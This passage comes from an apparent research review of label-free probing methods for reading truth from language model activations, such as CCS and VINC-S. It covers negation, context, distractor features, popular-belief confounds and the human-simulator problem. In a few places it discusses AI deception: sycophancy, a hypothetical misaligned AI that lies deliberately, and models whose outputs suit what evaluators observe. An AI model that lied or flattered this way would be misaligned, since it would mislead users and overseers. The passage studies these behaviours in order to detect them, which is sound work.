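EleutherAI added paraphrase invariance to the principal-component method to produce VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The data consist of n claims, each in k paraphrases, along with the negation of every paraphrase. A direction w of length one gives each text a score, w · φ(x). For each claim, let a be the average score of its affirmative versions and b the average score of their negations. VINC-S chooses the w that maximises

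α[Var(a) + Var(b)] − 2γCov(a, b) − βI + σS

where α, β, γ and σ are weights of zero or more.

- The α term rewards directions along which different claims get very different scores. EleutherAI calls this confidence.
- The γ term rewards consistency under negation, as explained earlier.
- In the β term, I is the variance of scores among the paraphrases of one claim, averaged over claims and added up for the affirmative and negated versions. It is zero if every paraphrase of a claim gets the same score.
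- In the σ term, S is the variance between two numbers, the average score of true statements and the average score of false ones. This term needs labels. Used alone, it selects the direction from one class average to the other, a method known as difference in means.

Every term is quadratic in w, so the whole objective has the form wᵀAw for some symmetric matrix A. To maximise it while keeping the length of w at one, introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero. This gives 2Aw − 2λw = 0, or

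Aw = λw

which is the definition of an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the objective equals λ at such a point. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, which a computer can find without the random starting points of CCS. Since −w scores exactly as well as w, EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide which end meant "true".

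A toy example shows what the invariance term can and cannot do. Suppose a model has three unrelated directions, one for truth, one for popular belief and one for a quirk of wording, and that b = −a along each of them. The variance of a is 1 for truth, 1.2 for belief and 1.5 for wording. Paraphrases of the same claim vary by 0.1 along the first two directions and by 1 along the third. With α, β and γ set to 1 and no supervision, the objective takes these values:

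| Direction | Variance and covariance terms | Paraphrase penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Popular belief | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Quirk of wording | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The penalty makes the method select popular belief instead of wording. A larger β would also rank wording below truth, but no value of β could rank truth above popular belief, because paraphrasing changes both by the same small amount.

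The test described earlier trained probes in truthful contexts and evaluated them on harder questions in untruthful ones. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for the original principal-component method. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

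The comparison may understate the value of invariance. EleutherAI averaged every probe's scores over paraphrases before evaluating it and erased linear information about which paraphrase a text used, so even probes trained without the invariance term got some of its benefit. Still, there is good reason to expect little from invariance here, because rewording a question from a truthful context leaves the context truthful. Paraphrases therefore cannot help a learner separate what is true from what the context calls for.

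### Does truth keep its direction under negation?

Invariance must preserve truth as well as eliminate its rivals. If a model represents the truth of different kinds of statement along different directions, a linear probe that must treat every kind alike may lose accuracy.

Negation is the best-studied case. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, took up the finding that truth probes can fail on negated statements. Their explanation was that truth occupies two dimensions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

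τ · t_G + τπ · t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is negated. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, but negated ones separate along t_G − t_P. If t_P is longer than t_G and perpendicular to it, these two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and a probe fitted along the first gets negated statements backwards.

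Vicidomini observed an almost perfect example of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. The affirmative and negated directions were about 115 degrees apart (cosine −0.415). If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

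This causes trouble for methods that follow the largest source of variation. Vicidomini took pairs of statements that differed in one content word, mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones, and found the leading direction of the differences. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. This is expected from the lengths, since variance grows with the square of length and 1.6² is about 2.5. A researcher who assumed that the leading direction was truth would have misread either the affirmative or the negated statements.

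Schouten and Bloem replicated the structure in Llama-2-7b in 2025. The first of the three directions described earlier was truth, followed by τπ and then π. They compared all six pairs among four versions of each statement about a city, which named the right or wrong country, with or without a "not". Each of the three features differs in four of the six pairs, so the design favors none of them. The order therefore probably reflects how strongly the model represents each feature, which evidently varies between models or datasets.

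Suppose a researcher knows that Zadar is in either Croatia or Italy, but not which. "Zadar is in Croatia" and "Zadar is not in Italy" must then have the same truth value. Switching between them preserves τ but reverses both π and τπ, so requiring the same answer for both eliminates t_P and keeps t_G. The researcher can write such pairs without knowing any answers. However, anyone who believes the first statement will also believe the second, so this requirement does not eliminate popular belief.

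Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned this kind of consistency into a test of CCS probes. They paired harmful claims with safe ones, sometimes just by adding "not", and appended "Yes" and "No" to each. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the safe claim with "Yes" and "No", and r⁺ and r⁻ are those for the harmful claim, their contradiction index is

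p⁺r⁺ + p⁻r⁻

A probe that assigns "Yes" probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 to two opposite claims, and the remainders to "No", scores 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20, which indicates little contradiction. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every answer scores 0.5, and one that assigns "Yes" probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 to the two claims scores 0.77.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had represented the two sides consistently, but not those of the other models. The control is useful because a probe that responds only to an extra word should be unaffected by the replacement. But a low index does not show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe for what is socially acceptable to say, or one with its true and false ends reversed, could also score zero on these claims.

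### How context moves the truth direction

A probe should rate the claim "The children are wet" as more likely after the sentence "Four children are playing in some water", but a random string of characters should not change its answer. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used this contrast to measure unwanted sensitivity. They divided the change in a probe's output after a corrupted or unrelated premise by the change after a relevant one. A score of 1 means that the two changes were equally large.

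On science questions with Llama-2-7b, the most accurate logistic-regression probe trained without premises had error scores of 1.04 for corrupted premises and 0.90 for unrelated ones. Relevant premises moved its average probability in the right direction, from 0.50 without premises to 0.78 when they supported the hypothesis and 0.24 when they contradicted it. Training a probe on texts that included premises reduced the error scores to 0.52 and 0.58, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text.

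The correct response to context is not always clear. If the prompt asserts something false, a model might treat the assertion as true or rely on what it learned in training. Schouten and colleagues measured departures from both policies, and a probe cannot satisfy both when they conflict. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions leaned more towards treating the prompt's assertions as true. A researcher who imposes invariance to context must therefore first decide whether the probe should measure truth given the prompt or truth regardless of it.

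The direction that separates true from false answers can rotate when context is added. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured this rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, it subtracted the activation for a false answer from the activation for a true one, with and without context, and computed the angle between the two differences. The average angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but it never reached zero. In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, context that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the difference about 22 degrees more than random characters did.

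These angles probably exaggerate how much accuracy a probe would lose. A probe uses a direction shared by many statements, but the study compared differences one statement at a time, and each difference also contains variation specific to that statement. Suppose every difference is the sum of a shared truth direction of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 1, which changes when context is added. The cosine between the differences with and without context is then about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, even though the shared direction has not moved. The long conversations tested by Lampinen and colleagues are better evidence that context makes probes less accurate, because accurate CCS probes fell below chance in them.

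### Prompts and subject matter

The literal-reading instruction made label-free probes of Chinchilla 70B more accurate on TruthfulQA in both versions that Farquhar and colleagues tested. One version gave the instruction to a fictional Professor Smith, along with instructions to avoid common myths and give no answer unless certain. The other kept the instructions but removed the professor. Both versions helped most with probes that used principal components or clustering, and the differences in accuracy were less systematic in the other models.

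Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details, and that researchers have no principled way to choose a prompt. Choosing the one with the highest accuracy requires labels. The longer prompts may not be strictly harmless, however. TruthfulQA targets common myths, so an instruction to avoid them may change which answer the model treats as the one the prompt calls for. That would explain the higher accuracy, but it would also mean that the probes were detecting what the prompt called for.

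Punctuation also affects whether truth looks one-dimensional. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop and read the activation there, so that the last token was the same for true and false statements. Across six models, a full linear probe then had an average AUROC 0.094 higher than a single truth direction. Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer and the gap shrank to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional. Vicidomini attributes this to the answer word.

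The direction also varies with the subject. On CounterFact alone, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for the full probe. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the full probe had 0.841. So a linear probe could still distinguish true from false statements in the mixture fairly well, but the leading direction of the differences no longer matched truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a range of directions, some of which work across many domains and others in only one. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth. Yet training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked across them.

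Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion after training probes on more than 40 datasets. These results suggest that a widely shared truth direction may exist in current models. But both studies found it using labels from many domains, which label-free methods try to do without.

### Do stronger models represent truth more uniformly?

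These failures may occur because the models are weak. A model that handles negation and paraphrase poorly is unlikely to represent truth in the same way for every wording. EleutherAI thinks paraphrase invariance is more likely to help with future, more capable models and recommends testing it again. However, it also cites a 2023 experiment on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, in which paraphrase invariance did not help.

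Some evidence suggests that models represent truth more generally as they become more capable or are trained further. According to *How Context Shapes Truth*, Bao and colleagues found in 2025 that only the more capable models have consistent truth directions, and that a probe fitted to plain facts can also judge answers about a supplied passage. Sadiekh and colleagues tested models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The larger ones separated harmful from safe claims more accurately and had more consistent scores, and models trained to follow instructions were more stable under changes of polarity. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, models learn individual facts first and linearly separate true from false later, which also suggests that further training can make the representation of truth more general.

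Other results are less encouraging. Schouten and colleagues found that Llama-2-13b did not have consistently lower error scores than the 7-billion-parameter version. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the two larger models generally rotated their truth differences more for relevant context than for random text, while the two smaller ones often did the reverse. This suggests that larger models better distinguish relevant from irrelevant text, but their truth directions still move. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved sycophancy farther from other kinds of truth, so training that makes a model more useful can also make its representation of truth less uniform.

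The comparisons by Schouten and colleagues, by Sadiekh and colleagues, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* cover models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Those systems may well have a truth direction that barely changes under rewording, negation and changes of context. That would make a probe more reliable once the right direction was found, but it would not help a label-free method find it. A capable model could represent what an encyclopedia would state just as consistently, and invariance would not distinguish that direction from truth.

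## What fails when the model also represents surface features and people's beliefs?

Activations encode a text's wording, its tone, who might have written it and who would agree with it, as well as whether it is true. Researchers have studied how these other features mislead label-free methods, often by adding one to the data and checking whether the probe tracks it instead of truth.

### Reviews that end in "Banana"

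Farquhar and colleagues ran the inserted-word experiment mentioned earlier on IMDb film reviews. In each contrast pair, one text called the review positive and the other called it negative. They then added a full stop and the same word to both texts, using "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, so the word carried no information about the review.

They trained each method from 50 random starting points on activations from Chinchilla 70B. Besides CCS and the principal-component method, they tried k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews accurately. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and k-means predicted the added word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and in many runs the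 probe predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answers. In a plot of the three leading components, the reviews separated clearly by the added word and less clearly by sentiment. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so it can compete with truth only through its exclusive-or with whether the text says "positive" or "negative", as explained earlier. Here that exclusive-or was evidently a larger feature than truth.

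The outcome varied with the dataset and the model. In the DBpedia dataset, the task is to choose the right topic for a short passage from two options. In Chinchilla's activations, the correct choice was the most prominent feature and the added word came second. The principal-component method and k-means therefore did well on the real task, while CCS found the correct choice in some runs and the word in others. On T5-11B, an older Google model, every label-free method was near chance on DBpedia, although a labelled probe could solve the task. The added words affected results less on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, but some CCS runs still found them.

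### More natural distractions

Real datasets do not contain random words at the end of every text, so the "Banana" result could exaggerate the problem. Canavan and colleagues tried milder changes on school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt showed a correct solution and an incorrect one, followed by the claim that the first was better. They picked one of the solutions at random and either added exclamation marks and other punctuation, rewrote it in the past or future tense, or stated that a professor had reached the same answer.

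For most methods, changing the tense moved accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and adding punctuation moved it by less than 5. The professor's opinion lowered it by more than 10. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the model represents agreement with a person more strongly than punctuation or tense. Testing this would require measuring how much the activations vary along each feature.

Unlike a change of tense, a professor's opinion is normally good evidence. A model that tracked truth well could therefore become less sure of a correct solution after reading that a professor disagreed with it. Some of the drop may come from this misleading evidence changing the truth feature, rather than from the probe switching to another feature. A probe that had switched completely would have been right half the time.

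Canavan and colleagues also used two datasets that already contain a second property that a method could detect instead of the intended one. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method still matched the leaning labels better. The exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

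The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments posted on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was repeatedly prompting the model with its own earlier answers. The combined probes that had succeeded on LIAR failed here.

The LIAR result is more worrying than the "Banana" one because nobody deliberately added the competing feature and the model was explicitly asked for truth. But the result may also partly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. A reader can often guess a politician's leaning from a single sentence, while judging whether the sentence is accurate may require knowing a particular employment figure or voting record. An 8-billion-parameter model probably does not know many of these facts, so its activations may contain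 only a weak truth feature for a probe to find.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the fix proposed in 2024, which groups the activations into clusters and centres each cluster separately. It did not noticeably help against the professor's opinion. They also report that features such as text length made label-free methods perform poorly on the command sequences described earlier, even when half of the sequences were malicious. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length could barely have told them apart.

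They also explain the overconfident scores for political value claims described earlier. The model's answers in each round served as examples for the next, and it ended up marking every liberal answer as correct, which is a perfectly consistent way to divide the claims.

### Alice's opinions

Political leaning involves both wording and what certain people believe. To study beliefs more directly, Farquhar and colleagues invented a character called Alice. Their prompt described her as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and said that everyone copied her answers. After each review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion, positive or negative, again at random, and then asked for the model's own opinion.

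On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS picked up Alice's opinion much more consistently than it had picked up the added words. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several emphatic repetitions.

The probes may have detected matching words rather than a belief. The word "positive" or "negative" appears in Alice's opinion and again at the end of the text, so a probe could predict her opinion by detecting whether the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation fits the results equally well. Writing "Alice loved it" or "Alice hated it" instead would prevent the probes from relying on identical words, although the model could still match words by meaning.

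Their next experiment removed the stated opinion. The prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a passage. She answered correctly unless the passage was about a company, when she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new passage with no hint of Alice's answer. Half of these passages were about companies. The researchers used only the other half, where Alice was reliable, to decide which end of each probe meant "correct".

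On the company passages, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answers. The same runs did well on the other passages, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The principal-component method and k-means stayed accurate on both kinds of passage. However, a plot of the activations showed four clusters, one for each combination of correct choice and topic (company or non-company), so a different split would have been easy to find.

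Word matching cannot explain this result, but other explanations remain. Alice's answer is the exclusive-or of the correct choice and "the passage is about a company", and a model might encode that combination without representing Alice. The prompt also ends with Alice giving her answer, so her wrong answer should be the most likely next text. A probe that tracked the most likely next text would give the same results as one that tracked her opinion. The effect also did not appear in the other two models. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout, and those on T5-11B seem mostly to have learned whether a passage was about a company.

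### What happens when two views share a belief?

These experiments put an invented person's opinion in the prompt. A widespread misconception is a more serious problem, because it comes from the training data and the researcher may share it. A short calculation shows which classical assumption such a misconception violates.

Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and people believe 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Each statement has two views, perhaps from two models trained on much the same text. Both views are 1 if people believe the statement and 0 if they do not.

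Among the true statements, each view equals 1 with probability 0.9. If the views were independent given the truth, both would equal 1 on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the true statements. But they always match, so both equal 1 on 90% of them. The covariance between the views, given that a statement is true, is

0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09

where independence requires zero. The covariance is also 0.09 among the false statements (0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1). Now group the statements by belief instead. Among the statements people believe, both views are always 1, so they cannot vary together and their covariance is zero. The same is true among the statements people disbelieve, where both views are always 0.

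The belief therefore satisfies the independence condition exactly, while truth violates it. A learner searching for a hidden label that makes the views independent will recover the belief. The table compares the actual answers with those predicted under each label.

| Answers of the two views | Actual share | Expected if the label is truth | Expected if the label is the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
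| Both 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Both 0 | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| One of each | 0% | 18% | 0% |

After 100 statements, the data are (0.50/0.41)¹⁰⁰, or about 400 million, times more probable if the label is belief than if it is truth, so more unlabelled data makes the learner more certain of the wrong label.

Blum and Mitchell's graph gives the same result. All the statements people believe form one component, and all those they disbelieve form another. The four compatible labellings are the one that matches people's beliefs, its reverse, the one that marks every statement true and the one that marks every statement false. None of these matches the truth, because each component contains both true and false statements.

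Real views would copy the belief imperfectly. Suppose each misreports it on 5% of statements, and these errors are independent. The covariance given truth falls to 0.073, but the covariance given the belief is still zero. The two views now agree on 90.5% of statements. From this agreement rate, the earlier formula, a² + (1 − a)², gives an accuracy of 95%, and the formula for three views would give the same figure. This is the correct accuracy for reporting the belief, but each view matches the truth on only 86% of statements.

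*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, groups of classifiers copy hidden sources, which the paper compares to unobserved teachers. Two classifiers with the same teacher are independent given the teacher's answer, but not given the right answer, so a high correlation between them is not evidence that either is accurate.

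They also found a way to detect shared teachers without labels. Let rᵢⱼ be the covariance between the answers of classifiers i and j, coded as 1 and −1. If four classifiers all have different teachers, then

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = 0

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 both copy the common belief with 95% accuracy. Classifiers 3 and 4 match the truth 86% of the time, and their errors are independent of everything else given the truth. Then r₁₂ is 0.81 and every other covariance is about 0.52. The difference is 0.81 × 0.52 − 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.15, so some of the classifiers must share a source.

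This can improve predictions in practice. Jaffe and colleagues tested it on three datasets from a competition to find cancer-related mutations, in which many laboratories built their own classifiers. Their method had error rates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a similar method that assumed independence, and 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3% for a simple majority vote.

The test is less useful against a belief that every view shares. If all four classifiers copy the common belief with 95% accuracy, every covariance is 0.81 and the difference is zero, as it would be for four classifiers that were independent given the truth. Even when the test detects two sources, it may not show which of them is truth. In the example, the covariances would be the same if classifiers 1 and 2 reported the truth and classifiers 3 and 4 copied a belief. To do better, a researcher needs several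 groups of views whose errors have nothing in common, and models trained on the same human text may not provide them.

### Do the other conditions exclude the belief?

A person with coherent beliefs who accepts a statement will reject its negation, just as the negation of a true statement is false. A probe for that person's beliefs can therefore have a CCS loss of zero. Real people are not perfectly coherent, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. But the experiments on polarity showed that the truth features of current models also behave inconsistently under negation, so a belief needs only to be about as coherent as the model's truth feature to compete with it.

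Rewording a claim does not separate its popularity from its truth either. Invariance can still eliminate a rival to truth if the researcher knows how to change that rival alone. A researcher who suspected the word "Banana" could swap it for "Shed" and require the same answer, and one who suspected Alice's influence could reverse her opinion. Common misconceptions allow no comparable edit, because no rewording of the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains makes it unpopular while leaving it false.

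People hold many beliefs confidently, including false ones, so a feature for popular belief can easily satisfy the low-density assumption that few statements lie near the boundary. It can even have a lower CCS loss than the truth feature. Suppose the belief feature gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to the two members of a pair, while a less certain truth feature gives 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is 0.0025 for the belief feature and 0.04 for the truth feature.

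But on questions about which people have no opinion, a belief feature should give two probabilities near 0.5, for a loss of about 0.25. If such questions make up more than about 15% of the dataset, the belief feature's average loss rises above 0.04 and CCS favors the truth feature. This works only if the model represents the answers to those questions. Otherwise, its truth feature will also give probabilities near 0.5.

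### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues described the same difficulty in 2021 as the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. In their camera example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts the camera footage. A second part, the reporter, answers questions about what has happened, such as whether the diamond is still there, and can use all of the predictor's internal calculations.

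For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the person asking the questions both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. The predictor's variables may be very different from the person's. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A direct translator converts the predictor's description into the person's, so it reports where the predictor places the diamond, even if the camera shows something else.

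A human simulator calculates what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, without using most of what the predictor has computed. If a robber has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

In training, people label simple cases that they fully understand. The two reporters give identical answers on these cases, so their losses are identical and give training no basis for favouring the translator. If people mislabel some of the cases, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. In the common-belief example, if people label statements by what they believe, a perfect truth probe will appear wrong on 10% of them and a perfect belief probe will appear right on all of them.

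*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, whose internal features may track the facts while their outputs suit what an evaluator can observe. The reporter in Christiano's example can itself compute what a person would think, but a linear probe can only read what is already in the activations. A probe can therefore act as a human simulator only if the language model has already done the simulation.

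Representing people's beliefs should help a language model in training, which consists mostly of predicting what people write. Some direct evidence also suggests that models represent belief separately from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish statements that people in a historical era believed from statements they considered false. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of their truth probe, so they regard acceptance in an era as a different property from truth.

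This suggests that a label-free search could find a belief direction. That direction may not represent belief in particular, because a probe for plausible wording might separate the same statements. The two scores can also be correlated even if the directions are perpendicular. If most of the statements a model reads about are both true and widely believed, activations far along one direction will tend to be far along the other.

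### How many features resemble truth?

The problem might be manageable if popular belief were the only serious rival to truth. Burns expected capable models to represent only a small number of truth-like features consistently. A model would often benefit from working out whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but rarely from working out whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the text mentioned him. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information, enough to distinguish two to eight candidates, would pick out the model's own belief. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not change the problem much.

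Burns planned to find these features one at a time. After finding one with a low loss, a researcher would look for another low-loss feature that was uncorrelated with the first. This second search is harder if the first feature closely approximates truth.

Suppose the search finds the common belief B first, and code both B and the truth T as 1 or −1. With 90% agreement, their correlation is 0.8. The search would therefore reject truth itself, and the part of truth that is uncorrelated with the belief is

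T − 0.8B

This uncorrelated remainder has the right sign on every statement. But on the 90% of statements where truth and belief agree, its value is only 0.2 or −0.2, so a little noise can reverse its sign. If the activations give T with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, a probe for truth would be about 98% accurate, but the remainder would be only 69% accurate. Most of the remainder's scores would also lie close to the boundary, which CCS penalises. Allowing some correlation would avoid this, but the search could then return many mixtures of truth and belief as separate candidates.

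Once the candidates are known, the researcher has to identify which one is the model's own belief. Burns proposed a test, originally suggested by Beth Barnes, that uses questions too hard for any person. A feature for what people would say should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, while a feature for what a superhuman model believes should give probabilities near 0 or 1. The same effect raised the loss of the belief feature in the calculation above.

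The test would not expose a feature for what some better-informed character would say. Burns considers one such case, in which a model also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. If that system lies deliberately, and simulating it requires keeping track of when it lies, then the feature for what it would say should contain more information about where the two features disagree than the feature for the model's own belief does. Burns presents this as a rough sketch, and it depends on a guess about how models simulate liars.

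The model's own belief is hard to define in a way that an experiment can check. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as a position that the model, acting as its usual helpful assistant, states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and discard the questions that the assistant gets wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether a probe can recover what a model knows while it plays a character who denies it. But on the remaining questions the default belief always matches the facts, and most people's beliefs probably do too. The test can therefore distinguish the model's belief from the character's, but is much less able to distinguish it from a common human belief.

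Farquhar and colleagues expect a much longer list of candidates, because features that represent many different people's beliefs help a model predict text. They also expect these features to satisfy negation and most of the consistency conditions that researchers might add later, because any reasonably coherent person's beliefs do. They regard this as speculation about future methods, although they expect those methods to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana".

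Much of the disagreement depends on what "consistently" means. Burns was counting features that a model represents for almost any question, while many of the features on Farquhar's list may appear only when the text makes them relevant. The experiments with Alice fit both positions because the prompts were about her. Burns had already allowed for this exception, using Bill Gates as the example.

The LIAR results are harder to reconcile with a short list of truth-like features, because the prompts contained no character and asked directly about factual correctness. The political statements alone were enough to lead most methods to find political leaning. Leaning is a good guide to who would accept a claim, though it is not quite the same as a group's belief, since people may reject a false claim from their own side. Other subjects divide people along different lines, so a researcher who had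 listed every truth-like feature for questions about politics would have to start again for medicine, where the relevant beliefs might be those of doctors, patients or followers of a popular diet.

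## What fixes which side is true?

Even when a label-free method finds the right feature, it returns a direction in activation space that separates statements into two groups without identifying which group is true.

The ambiguity comes from the rule that exactly one text in each contrast pair is true. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change this rule, so it can't distinguish a probe from the opposite probe, which replaces every probability p with 1 − p. Counting the texts on each side doesn't help either, because half of the texts are true whatever the questions are.

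The original CCS loss is not perfectly symmetric. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, but their mirror image, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.02. The difference comes from the confidence term, which is lower for whichever pair sums to less than one, and this has no connection with truth. The corrected loss described earlier, which Schouten and Bloem also use, removes the asymmetry.

### How published methods choose the sign

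In practice, researchers use labels to choose the sign, as EleutherAI and Burns and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Canavan and colleagues did the same for their fully label-free probes, choosing whichever sign gave the higher AUROC.

Using labels to choose the sign adds only one bit of supervision, but it raises the accuracy expected by chance. *CCS on compound sentences*, which tests Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, includes probes with random directions as a baseline. On simple answers to TruthfulQA questions, these probes averaged 60% accuracy with Llama 2 and 65% with Llama 3. Without labels, the average should be about 50%, because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely and their accuracies sum to 100%. The averages were higher evidently because the paper used labels to choose the signs.

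Choosing the sign separately for each test set can also hide a reversal. Vicidomini's direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.079 on negated ones, but a researcher who chose the sign again on the negated statements would report 0.921. The same problem may affect the transfer experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, but the researchers' description suggests that they chose the sign for each test set. If so, the same end of the probe might not have corresponded to "right" on every dataset.

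### Learning from a single label

Blum and Mitchell's co-training theorem avoids this ambiguity because it starts from a weak predictor, which already indicates which class is which. Blum (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives the example of the word "syllabus" appearing on a third of course pages but only a sixth of other pages. Someone who knows this can guess that pages with the word are course pages and be right often enough to start co-training.

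Balcan and Blum showed that, for linear separators, a learner can start from random guesses and use a single label at the end. They keep Blum and Mitchell's assumptions about the two views. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random flat boundary through the origin.
2. Use its guesses on one view as noisy labels to train a classifier on the other view.
3. Repeat this many times, discard classifiers that give nearly every example the same label, and keep the one whose answers on the two views disagree least.
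4. Use the labelled example to choose between this classifier and its opposite.

Random boundaries work because many are slightly better than chance. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between an example and the direction perpendicular to the true boundary. If a random boundary's perpendicular direction is within 90° of the true one, the probability of misclassifying the example is at most 1/2 − γ/π, or 46.8% if γ is 0.1. Training on the second view can boost such a weak guess into an accurate classifier. But half of random boundaries point the opposite way, and boosting turns those into accurate classifiers with true and false reversed.

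Disagreement is a good guide because a classifier whose answers on the two views rarely differ must be close to one of the four labellings that independence leaves. Suppose a classifier answers "true" on a share a of the false statements. Its answers on the two views of a false statement are independent, so they differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which is small only if a is close to 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to the true statements. If the classes are balanced and the overall disagreement is 1%, the classifier gives the same answer to about 99% of each class.

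One label is enough for the final step only because the surviving classifier is very accurate. If it is wrong on 1% of examples, a random label will mislead the learner 1% of the time. Balcan and Blum also warn that if the assumptions might not hold, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε more labels to check that the error is below ε. For an error of 5%, that is about 20 labels.

Independence given truth is implausible for activations, so a result that requires only the weak dependence described earlier is more relevant. In *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017), Blum and Mansour proved that one label is still enough under this weaker condition. But they also assume that the true boundary passes through the origin with a margin around it, and that the data have their centre of mass at the origin.

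*Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024) restates the key lemma. If two classifiers disagree on less than a fraction ε of the examples, they are within 4ε/α of one of the same four labellings, where α is the constant in the weak-dependence condition. With α = 0.1, a disagreement of 0.1% guarantees a distance of at most 4%. The lemma guarantees nothing in the ten-topic example, because α would have to be zero.

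The requirement about the centre of mass resembles the centring in CCS. If we treat the "Yes" and "No" activations as two views, subtracting each group's mean puts both centres at the origin. This rules out a probe that gives every question the same answer.

However, Blum and Mansour assume that the *correct* boundary also passes through the origin, and centring cannot ensure this. In the earlier toy case, if 90% of the answers are yes, the difference between the centred activations is 0.4 for the yes questions and −3.6 for the rest. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 would put about a third of the yes questions on the wrong side of zero. Neither kind of centring determines the sign, because negating every activation leaves the centre at the origin.

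### How often does a label pick the right sign?

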